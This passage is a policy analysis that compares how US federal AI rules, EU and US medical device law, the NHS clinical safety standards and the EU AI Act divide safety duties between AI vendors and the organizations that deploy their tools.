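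Agencies need information from vendors to do this well. A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers language models and treats M-25-21 as still in force. Agencies must ask vendors for documents on training, risk mitigation and test scores, along with user guides and acceptable-use policies, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These would help an agency choose a model, but general scores cannot replace tests on the agency's own cases. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its own AI contract clause around the end of September 2026. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found relief among people who had commented on earlier drafts, but also worries about how the clause would work in practice.

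### How agencies have applied the AI rules

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the high-impact share at about 12%. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are. These figures are self-reported, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that some offices are unsure what to report.

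Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop the use. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

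Other agencies changed the label, as the Department of Energy did when it moved two general-purpose Microsoft assistants at a national laboratory out of the high-impact category. This exempted them from the minimum practices. The change may have been correct, but the same assistant could draft emails for one employee and help another decide someone's security clearance, and a single label for the whole product doesn't separate these uses.

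Waivers were rare. Relabelling a use probably looks easier to agencies than defending a waiver, although the memorandum also requires a written determination and a public summary when an agency decides that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security published its AI inventory update in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a justification and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also removed the safeguard entries for a licence-plate tool and moved it back to pilot status, though the department had said it became operational in September 2025. FedScoop had reported before the deadline that ICE had started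 using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs taken in the field, without finishing the app's impact assessment. An assessment done after agents have started using a tool is much less likely to stop its use.

The clearest dispute over which uses need extra scrutiny concerns hiring. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the result gives the decision its own justification. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the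 Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly influence a decision even if a person makes it.

OPM's argument depends on officials actually doing the review. An official who receives 400 machine-written summaries and reads a dozen of the applications behind them has not independently justified the other 388 decisions. Staff shortages make this a practical concern. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called human review "untenable" after job cuts. The official was not discussing OPM's advice, but an agency with too few reviewers has little basis for relying on that advice.

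### Weighing the delay

Every extra approval takes time. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that acquisition and security processes often take so long that agencies get outdated technology, FedScoop reported. Because AI models change every few months, delay is a bigger problem for them than it was for payroll software. The White House (2025) promised in its fact sheet on the AI rules that accountability would follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals".

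The benefits are harder to count, because accidents that don't happen leave few records. Requiring approval for the airline can stop a weak operator from flying a sound aircraft across an ocean, and a route check can keep a heavy train off a weak bridge. The federal AI inventories do show withdrawals. ICE retired a résumé screener it had introduced only in January 2026 and a tool that had scored people since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. FedScoop reported no official explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether a test exposed a fault or the tools weren't useful.

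A federal office that wants an AI tool for one form cannot spread the cost of approval the way airlines can, over aircraft that fly for decades. It therefore makes sense to reserve the full process for uses that could seriously harm someone and to reuse evidence wherever the conditions match. Deciding which uses qualify then becomes the most consequential step, but M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer only for uses that stay in the high-impact category. A downgrade needs a written explanation from an official of the agency that wants to use the tool. Independently reviewing the 110 downgraded uses would have increased the number of high-impact reviews by about a quarter.

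## Medical devices and the division between manufacturer and hospital

European medical device law places most safety duties on the manufacturer and very few on the hospital. The main statute, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has applied since May 2021 and leaves the organization of medical care to national law. But a hospital that changes what a device is for can legally become its manufacturer and take on nearly all of a manufacturer's duties. This rarely happens with a scanner but can easily happen with software, because a hospital can give some programs a new purpose by typing a few sentences.

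### What the manufacturer has to show

Software counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The manufacturer sets that purpose in the label, instructions, clinical evaluation and sales material. The EU's Court of Justice has also looked to the manufacturer's intention. A recital to the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) excludes general-purpose software, such as a spreadsheet program, even when a hospital uses it in intensive care.

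Article 10 sets out the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must manage risks throughout the device's life, evaluate it clinically, keep technical documentation, run a quality system, and correct or withdraw the device if it proves unsafe. It must also have enough financial cover for possible liability claims. The PIP scandal had shown the need for this cover, since women with faulty implants could recover little from the bankrupt manufacturer.

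The amount of outside checking depends on the device's risk class. Rule 11, in the MDR's annex on classification, sets the class for software.

| What the manufacturer intends the software to do | Class | Notified body needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb | Yes |
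| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | Yes |
| Monitor physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | Yes |
| Serve any other medical purpose | I | Generally no |

Nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment therefore needs assessment by a notified body. For class IIa, it audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical documentation for a sample of the manufacturer's devices. For class III, it reviews the documentation for every device.

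The manufacturer also needs clinical evidence. For a program that finds lung nodules, the manufacturer has to show that what the program measures is linked to the disease, that the program measures it reliably, and that the results are clinically useful for the intended patients. The last requirement overlaps with the question of whether a hospital should use the program, but the evidence comes from the hospitals in the studies. A hospital with older scanners or sicker patients may get different results.

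Post-market follow-up should fill some of that gap. The manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data after the sale, and must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. It depends on hospitals for this information, but the MDR only requires member states to encourage health professionals to report incidents, so any firm duty to report has to come from national law. US hospitals, by contrast, must tell both the federal regulator and the manufacturer about any death that a device may have caused.

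### How a hospital becomes a manufacturer

Article 16 gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who sells a device under their own name, changes its intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance. A distributor can put its own brand on a device without taking on these duties if it and the manufacturer agree that the label will name the manufacturer as responsible. The duties also don't apply to someone who adapts a device for one patient without changing its purpose, such as a technician fitting a wheelchair.

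It is often unclear when someone has changed a device's purpose. A radiologist who uses an adult chest program once on a tall teenager has gone outside its intended purpose but has probably not given it a new one. A hospital whose written protocol sends every child's scan through the same program comes much closer to doing so. The MDR sets no threshold between the two cases.

Article 22 covers companies that combine devices and sell them as a set. If all the devices carry the CE mark and the combination stays within the limits specified by their manufacturers, the company checks that the parts work together and signs a statement, and the set needs no further CE mark. But if one of the devices has no CE mark, or the combination doesn't fit the parts' original purposes, the set counts as a new device and the company as its manufacturer. A company that added a language model to rewrite a certified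 detection program's findings before the doctor sees them would probably count as the manufacturer of a new device, because the rewriting has its own medical purpose.

A hospital that builds a device for its own patients can use the exemption in Article 5(5) of the MDR, which requires neither a notified body nor a CE mark. The device still has to meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. The hospital needs a suitable quality system, must publish a declaration about the device, and must review its experience of using the device. It also has to justify in its records why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs at the right level of performance. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

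Under the exemption, the hospital both certifies the device and authorizes its use, with no outside check beforehand. This makes sense for a rare condition that no company would find profitable, and the hospital knows its patients better than any vendor. It makes less sense if the hospital's "manufacturing" consists of writing instructions for a rented language model. Like the software firm in the hiring example, the hospital would then have to vouch for a model it can't inspect.

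### Off-label use in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves a device for stated indications, meaning the conditions and patients for which the manufacturer may market it. FDA calls this "marketing authorization", but it is a form of certification, because FDA doesn't decide whether a particular hospital should use the device. By statute, FDA's powers do not limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. This allows off-label use, meaning use outside the indications, though manufacturers may not promote it.

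Off-label use lets doctors treat people whom no trial included, such as many children. A trained and licensed doctor examines each patient, decides whether the device suits the patient, and can face a malpractice claim if the decision was careless.

This argument is weaker for software. When a hospital connects a program to its records system and applies it to every admission, it makes one decision for thousands of patients, and most of their doctors have no part in it. The freedom to use devices off-label protects a doctor's judgment about an individual patient, and a hospital-wide setting may involve very little of that judgment.

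### Software that stays outside US device law

Some clinical software never needs FDA's permission. In 2016 Congress removed certain decision-support functions from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the four criteria, all of which a function must meet to stay outside device law:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
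- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

FDA had published an earlier interpretation in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee said it imposed conditions that arguably were not in the statute. FDA replaced this interpretation on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version of the new one on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual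 that the agency made such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

Under the new guidance, FDA still considers that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third criterion. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, even though the number of reasonable options may vary from patient to patient.

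FDA also considers urgency. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from this leniency, but one that uses the same data to predict a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains a device. FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when they have little time to think. Software that searches records for sepsis and raises an alarm is a device for the same reason, though hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis predictor without FDA clearance.

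Whether a program meets the fourth criterion depends partly on what its developer tells users. In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has time to consider the suggestion. The program is still a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed which information it uses, how independent the test data were, or which variables influenced each recommendation. If the developer gave doctors enough of this information, the program could meet the criterion and would then need no certification.

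This approach replaces an outside check with the judgment of an informed user. It works fairly well for a program that matches a patient to a published guideline, since a doctor can read the guideline. A language model can give a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, so a doctor who is convinced by the explanation has not checked the basis of the recommendation. The policy shares a weakness with the Office of Personnel Management's advice on hiring, because both assume that a busy professional will do the review. FDA also has no complete list of such software, since developers do not have to register functions that are not devices.

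### England's two safety cases

England requires a written safety assessment from the hospital as well as the manufacturer. The National Health Service (NHS) has paired standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use their products. They cover software whether or not it is a medical device. Under each standard, a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the work.

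The main product is a clinical safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the technology is acceptably safe. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a 2022 study protocol, traces the method to the nuclear industry and contrasts it with approaches that presume a product is safe if it follows certain technical standards. Whoever writes a safety case has to identify the hazards and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable in a particular clinical setting.

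Under DCB0129, the manufacturer identifies what could go wrong because of the product's design, estimates the risks, reduces them and records the results in a hazard log. It must update this work when the product changes or users report incidents. Every customer can rely on the same safety case.

Under DCB0160, each hospital does a similar analysis for its own deployment, covering installation, everyday use, updates and retirement. It can't reuse another hospital's safety case, because that hospital may have different staff, workflows and connected systems. The hospital decides which remaining risks to accept and puts local controls in place.

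Concentric Health's *Clinical safety case report* shows how a supplier can identify the hazards that a hospital must help control. The company makes an application for recording patients' consent to treatment. Its safety officer judged all the identified risks tolerable and found that the company needed to do nothing more. But the hospital has to put controls in place for ten to twelve hazards, depending on which other systems the application connects to. The company marks these in its log with a DCB0160 tag. This is more useful than a general warning in a manual because the hospital can see which hazard each control addresses.

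Concentric Health also offers hospitals a draft of their own report, the *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. The hospital inserts its name and can copy the list of local controls from the supplier's log. The template already concludes that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation. This saves work for a short-staffed hospital, but unless its safety officer changes whatever doesn't fit, the hospital could adopt an assessment that the supplier wrote without visiting the ward.

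*Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160*, from the consultancy 8fold Governance, describes the process under the paired standards as essential but often misunderstood, and finds that the standards sometimes create unnecessary complexity or duplication in practice.

### How many deployments have both safety cases

Few hospitals have completed both safety cases for all their software. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in England in early 2025. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave usable figures on how much software and other digital technology they used, totaling 14,747 deployments. The researchers counted a product once for each organization using it, because each deployment needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

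At the median organization, 25.6% of deployments had both safety cases. Thirteen organizations reported both for every deployment, and 16 had neither for any deployment. Across all deployments with data on assurance, about 17% had both and 70% had neither.

The survey measured paperwork, so some undocumented products may be safe, and some hospitals may have discussed the risks without writing a report. The inventories also look unreliable. NHS provider trusts, which run hospitals and other services, reported anything from three products to 1,115, and 21 of the 134 trusts reported ten or fewer. A trust that reports only three digital products has probably missed some, and it can't assess the ones it missed.

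The workload partly explains the gap. The median provider trust reported 49 products, each of which needs a separate local assessment and later updates. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* notes that a single general practice may not have the necessary expertise and suggests asking the organization that commissions its services for advice. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, even though errors can spread widely. For example, a coding mistake in the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator forced clinicians to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients.

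NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. This duty is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements. Since July 2025, NHS information standards can instead carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these powers.

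NHS England began reviewing the standards in December 2024, and its public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. In 11 focus groups held beforehand, suppliers, care providers and safety officers all supported keeping the requirements mandatory. They also wanted stricter rules for riskier products, better monitoring after installation and clearer consequences for organizations that ignore the standards. Every group found gaps in the standards, including on AI. NHS England plans to publish its response and then revise the standards. The 2018 versions remain in use until then.

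In October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The changes include monitoring AI devices for as long as they are in use. This could give manufacturers better evidence from hospitals, but it wouldn't replace a hospital's own assessment of a product before use.

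### A chat assistant that begins to suggest priorities

Suppose a hospital pays for a general chat assistant that its vendor advertises for office work. Doctors begin using it to summarize patients' notes. A few months later, the emergency department gives the assistant a standing instruction to read the notes on each new arrival and suggest a priority from one to five.

A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill someone. But the EU's MDR probably doesn't apply, because the vendor has given the assistant no medical purpose. If the vendor began advertising the summaries as an aid to diagnosis, it would probably become a device manufacturer. US law gives a similar result. Even if the vendor marketed the assistant to doctors for this task, the assistant could stay outside device law if it met all four criteria, because FDA includes patient summaries such as discharge papers among the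 functions that can qualify.

In England, the hospital should have the vendor's DCB0129 safety case and its own before doctors rely on the AI's first summary. It may also have to consider medical device law at this stage. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn consultations into written notes, treated summarizing with generative AI as likely to make a product a medical device. A vendor that sells to offices of all kinds may have no DCB0129 safety case. The hospital could then refuse the product, press the vendor to write a safety case, or try to analyse the design risks itself with little knowledge of the model.

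By instructing the assistant to triage patients, the hospital gives it a medical purpose. Article 16 of the MDR, which covers changes to a device's purpose, doesn't quite fit because the assistant was not a device before. The hospital has more likely made a new device for its own use. To rely on the in-house exemption, it would have to show that no equivalent product could meet its patients' needs, which is hard if a company already sells suitable triage software. Without the exemption, it would need a notified body to assess the software, probably as a class IIb or III device, because giving a low priority to someone having a heart attack could be fatal.

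In the United States, a company that sold this triage function would normally need FDA's clearance or approval. FDA treats software that advises whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a major centre as a device, even if it works only from written findings. But the hospital in this example isn't selling anything. FDA's rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for their own practice, but it is unclear how far this exemption covers a whole hospital. The rule on off-label use doesn't clearly apply either, because it covers legally marketed devices and nobody has marketed the assistant as one.

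The English hospital has to revise its DCB0160 safety case and would also have to address UK device law. One new hazard is that the assistant could rank a quiet patient with sepsis below a talkative one with a sprained ankle. As a control, the hospital could require the nurse to record a priority before seeing the assistant's suggestion. It could then compare the two records over several weeks and stop using the assistant if it missed patients the nurses had caught.

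If nobody has written a standing instruction, and a nurse pastes notes into a chat assistant and asks which patient is sickest, it is much harder to say that anyone has manufactured a device. The decision then rests with the nurse, under whatever policy the hospital has on chat assistants.

### Device law and the AI Act

In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, and the AI Board published non-binding joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the MDR and the AI Act work together. The manufacturer of an AI device will normally be the provider under the AI Act, and a hospital that uses it will be the deployer. The manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation and one quality system for both laws.

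Whether AI in a medical device counts as high-risk depends largely on the device's class under device law. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI is high-risk only if it is the regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and the product requires third-party conformity assessment. Most class I software therefore falls outside this category. Devices that hospitals make for themselves under Article 5(5) apparently do too, because they need no notified body.

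A triage system can still be high-risk by another route, because the AI Act also lists emergency healthcare triage as a high-risk use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that the provider of a system covered by both routes follows the assessment procedure in device law. The duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. A triage system covered by both probably has to meet the earlier date.

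Notified bodies that already work under device law may also assess high-risk AI in devices, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in regulated products begin. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act, and manufacturers could have to wait for assessments if few bodies have one by then.

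In December 2025, the Commission proposed a broader revision of the device rules that would place some software in a lower risk class, ease the conditions for in-house devices, and move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and lawmakers build its requirements into the product law instead. Under the present system, software that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body and would usually stop being high-risk under the AI Act too.

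The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal. When they amended the AI Act in July 2026, they moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. They also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where AI Act duties may be limited because product law already gives equivalent protection. Device manufacturers may therefore get some relief even if the move to Section B fails.

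The changes to machinery law suggest what the move could mean for hospitals. The European Union requires the Commission to add to machinery law the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality systems, logs, monitoring and incident reports. These mainly concern providers and do not include Article 26, which contains the main duties of deployers. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, a hospital using certified software to read X-rays would have no duty under the AI Act to monitor it or assign competent people to oversee it. Those duties would have to come from the revised device law or national rules. A hospital using an emergency triage system would probably keep its AI Act duties, because triage is also a use listed in the Act.

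## How the EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer

Annex III of the AI Act lists about 25 uses of AI, including emergency triage, that lawmakers thought risky enough to regulate closely. A company must certify software for one of these uses before selling it. A hospital, bank or employer that deploys the software has its own duties, but it can carry out nearly all of them without anyone's permission.

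The Act also bans some practices outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, counts nine, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The newest ban, added by the July 2026 amendments and effective from 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a provider breaks this ban by selling a system that is meant to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. An advertising agency that uses a badly safeguarded image generator for lawful work has not broken this ban, though the generator's provider may have.

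### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, if that kind of product needs third-party assessment. This route applies fully to the products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. For those in Section B, such as cars, trains and now machinery, lawmakers put the AI requirements into the product laws instead.

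In July 2026 lawmakers clarified the term "safety component". In a lift, AI that stops the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function. AI that predicts which floor will be busy only shortens the wait, so it isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Lawmakers also excluded products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

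An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because of its intended purpose. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. These uses include marking exams, screening job applications, setting credit scores, examining asylum claims and helping judges interpret the law. Applying this test to a chat assistant with no single purpose is a separate problem.

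Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout would probably qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work, so software that ranks the candidates would remain high-risk.

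The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In July 2026 the European Union removed the requirement to include a short summary of that reasoning in the database entry, but the provider must still name the condition it relies on, and authorities can ask for the full assessment. By contrast, US agencies that remove a use from the high-impact category must publish a summary of their reasons.

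### What the provider has to do

In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and its first task is risk management. Article 9, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, requires the firm to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. As with machinery, the firm must first make the design safer, then add controls, then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

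Article 9 limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. If a recruiter rejects everyone with a score below 60 without reading their applications, the provider can warn against this and perhaps make it harder, but it doesn't manage the recruiter.

The data for training and testing the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The firm must check for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take account of the setting where customers will use the tool. A tool for Portuguese hospitals may need different data from one for Swedish warehouses. The firm did not choose the data on which the laboratory trained the model, so it depends on the laboratory for some of the evidence about the data. In exceptional cases, the firm may process sensitive data,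 such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

The Act sets no minimum accuracy. Before testing, the firm chooses its own measures and thresholds, which must suit the tool's purpose. It must then declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions, so an employer can at least compare products.

Before selling the tool, the firm must compile technical documentation with signed and dated test reports, a description of any pre-trained components from other companies, and the tool's accuracy for the groups of people it will assess. It must keep this file for ten years. The tool must log events automatically. The instructions must explain the intended purpose, the known circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups.

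The firm must also design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The firm can build oversight measures into the tool or specify measures for the employer to take. For remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though police and migration authorities can be exempt if the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

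A quality management system covers the firm itself. It consists of written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data, later changes and incident reports, and identifies the staff responsible for each. Small companies may use simpler procedures.

Once a hiring tool has passed its conformity assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes a physical or digital CE mark, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, declaration and instructions. Entries for police and migration systems go into a non-public section.

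### Who checks the provider's work

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, unless product law also covers the system. Under the procedure in Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

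The provider can use this self-assessment procedure even if it follows no harmonized standard. Under machinery law, by contrast, the maker of a hoist for people would need an outside review if it followed no such standard. A firm that sells software for examining asylum claims can choose how to meet the AI Act's requirements and judge for itself whether it has met them. The Commission can later require review by notified bodies in these areas if enough of them are available.

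The rule is stricter for biometric systems. Their provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonized standards or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can issue if standards are late or inadequate. A provider that has not fully applied either must use the Annex VII procedure, in which a notified body examines the quality system and the technical documentation. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

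An assessor under Annex VII has wider powers than TÜV Rheinland used at the implant maker PIP. It can obtain the training and test data where relevant, demand more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only if every other reasonable method has failed. It also carries out periodic audits after certification, and a certificate for a use in Annex III lasts at most four years. These powers would help an assessor find a biased data set, but would help less with a large language model because nobody can read its behaviour from its parameters.

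For products in Section A of Annex I, Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the assessment that product law already requires. The notified body that examines a lift or a scanner also examines its high-risk AI, with most of the same powers. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside check by applying harmonized standards. Under the amended article, they can still do so for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

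### What the deployer has to do

Most of the deployer's duties under Article 26 correspond to something the provider has already done.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns competent people with enough authority and support |
| Data | Checks the training and test data | Checks the input data it controls |
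| Monitoring | Collects experience from use and corrects faults | Watches the system and reports problems |
| Logs | Builds in logging and keeps the logs it controls | Keeps the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
| Registration | Registers the system | Registers its use, if it is a public authority |

The deployer's duty to follow the instructions gives the provider some control over how its system is used after the sale. If the hiring tool's instructions require a trained recruiter to read every application the tool recommends rejecting, an employer that skips this step breaks the law. An American doctor who uses a device off-label has more freedom. But a provider could protect itself by writing conditions that few customers will meet. The Act partly guards against this by requiring the provider to consider what knowledge and training it can expect of deployers.

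The deployer decides how to organize the oversight, and the Act doesn't specify how many applications one recruiter may review in an hour. In July 2026 lawmakers weakened the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers did not change the separate requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

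The employer must also make sure that any input data it controls suits the tool's purpose. If the software firm designed the tool for typed CVs in English, an employer that feeds it machine translations may get unreliable scores even though the tool works as designed.

If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell both the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. For example, a recruiter might notice that the tool rejects nearly every applicant over 50. The duty depends on somebody noticing the problem, and an employer that never compares scores by age is unlikely to notice this one. Article 26 sets no procedure for deciding when use may resume.

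Deployers must tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them, so a rejected job candidate should at least learn that the employer used AI. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work.

None of these duties requires formal permission to deploy. An employer that has bought a registered hiring tool, trained its recruiters and prepared the notice to applicants can start using the tool immediately. A public authority may not use a listed system that is missing from the EU database, but the provider submits the entry and no official has to approve it. A US agency must have someone sign a statement accepting the remaining risk of high-impact AI, but Article 26 does not require this of an employer, which can authorize the use simply by starting it.

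### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to examine how a system listed in Annex III would affect people's rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies and private organizations that provide public services. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

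The deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they could suffer and how people will oversee the system. It must also plan what to do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It has to update the assessment when these facts change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work but could lead to the same problem as when an English hospital adopts its supplier's draft safety case unchanged.

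A city council that screens applicants with the hiring tool has to make this assessment, but a private retailer that uses the same tool on ten times as many applicants generally doesn't, even though a wrong score harms a candidate equally. The retailer may still need a data protection impact assessment, a similar document under EU privacy law. The amended Article 27 lets deployers reuse parts of one.

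After finishing the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. Article 27 also sets no level of harm at which the deployer must abandon its plan, so a council could accurately describe a serious risk of discrimination and go ahead, though other laws might stop it. Under EU privacy law, by contrast, an organization that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

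### Where police need permission

Police need permission for some uses of biometric identification. Article 5 bans them from using live remote identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list, except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to search for suspects in serious crimes. Even then, their country must have passed a law that allows it.

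Under Article 5(3), a court or an independent administrative authority must approve each police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces in advance. It must find the use necessary, proportionate, and limited to the time, area and people that the purpose requires. The police must also have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment and registered the system. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

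Article 26(10) has a looser rule for searches of recorded footage. Police looking for a particular suspect or convicted person must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. So police who have a picture of a robber could apparently run it through a database to find a name, but would need approval to trace that person through a city's recorded video.

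In these cases, authorization is separate from certification, much as it is in aviation. The provider and its assessor examine the software, and the judge examines the reason for using it on particular people. Article 5 doesn't list the software's error rate among the matters for the judge to consider, though frequent false matches would surely affect whether a search is proportionate. A court can consider individual police searches, but it could not rule on every shortlist an employer draws up.

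The Act also uses "authorisation" for the permission a market surveillance authority can give a provider, under Article 46, to release a high-risk system before its assessment is complete. The authority can do this for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission relaxes the certification rules for a limited period and does not replace a court's approval of a police search.

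### Dates, standards and notified bodies

The duties on high-risk systems have been postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rule on police identifying people in live footage has applied since February 2025 as part of the Act's bans, but the rule on recorded footage is among the postponed duties.

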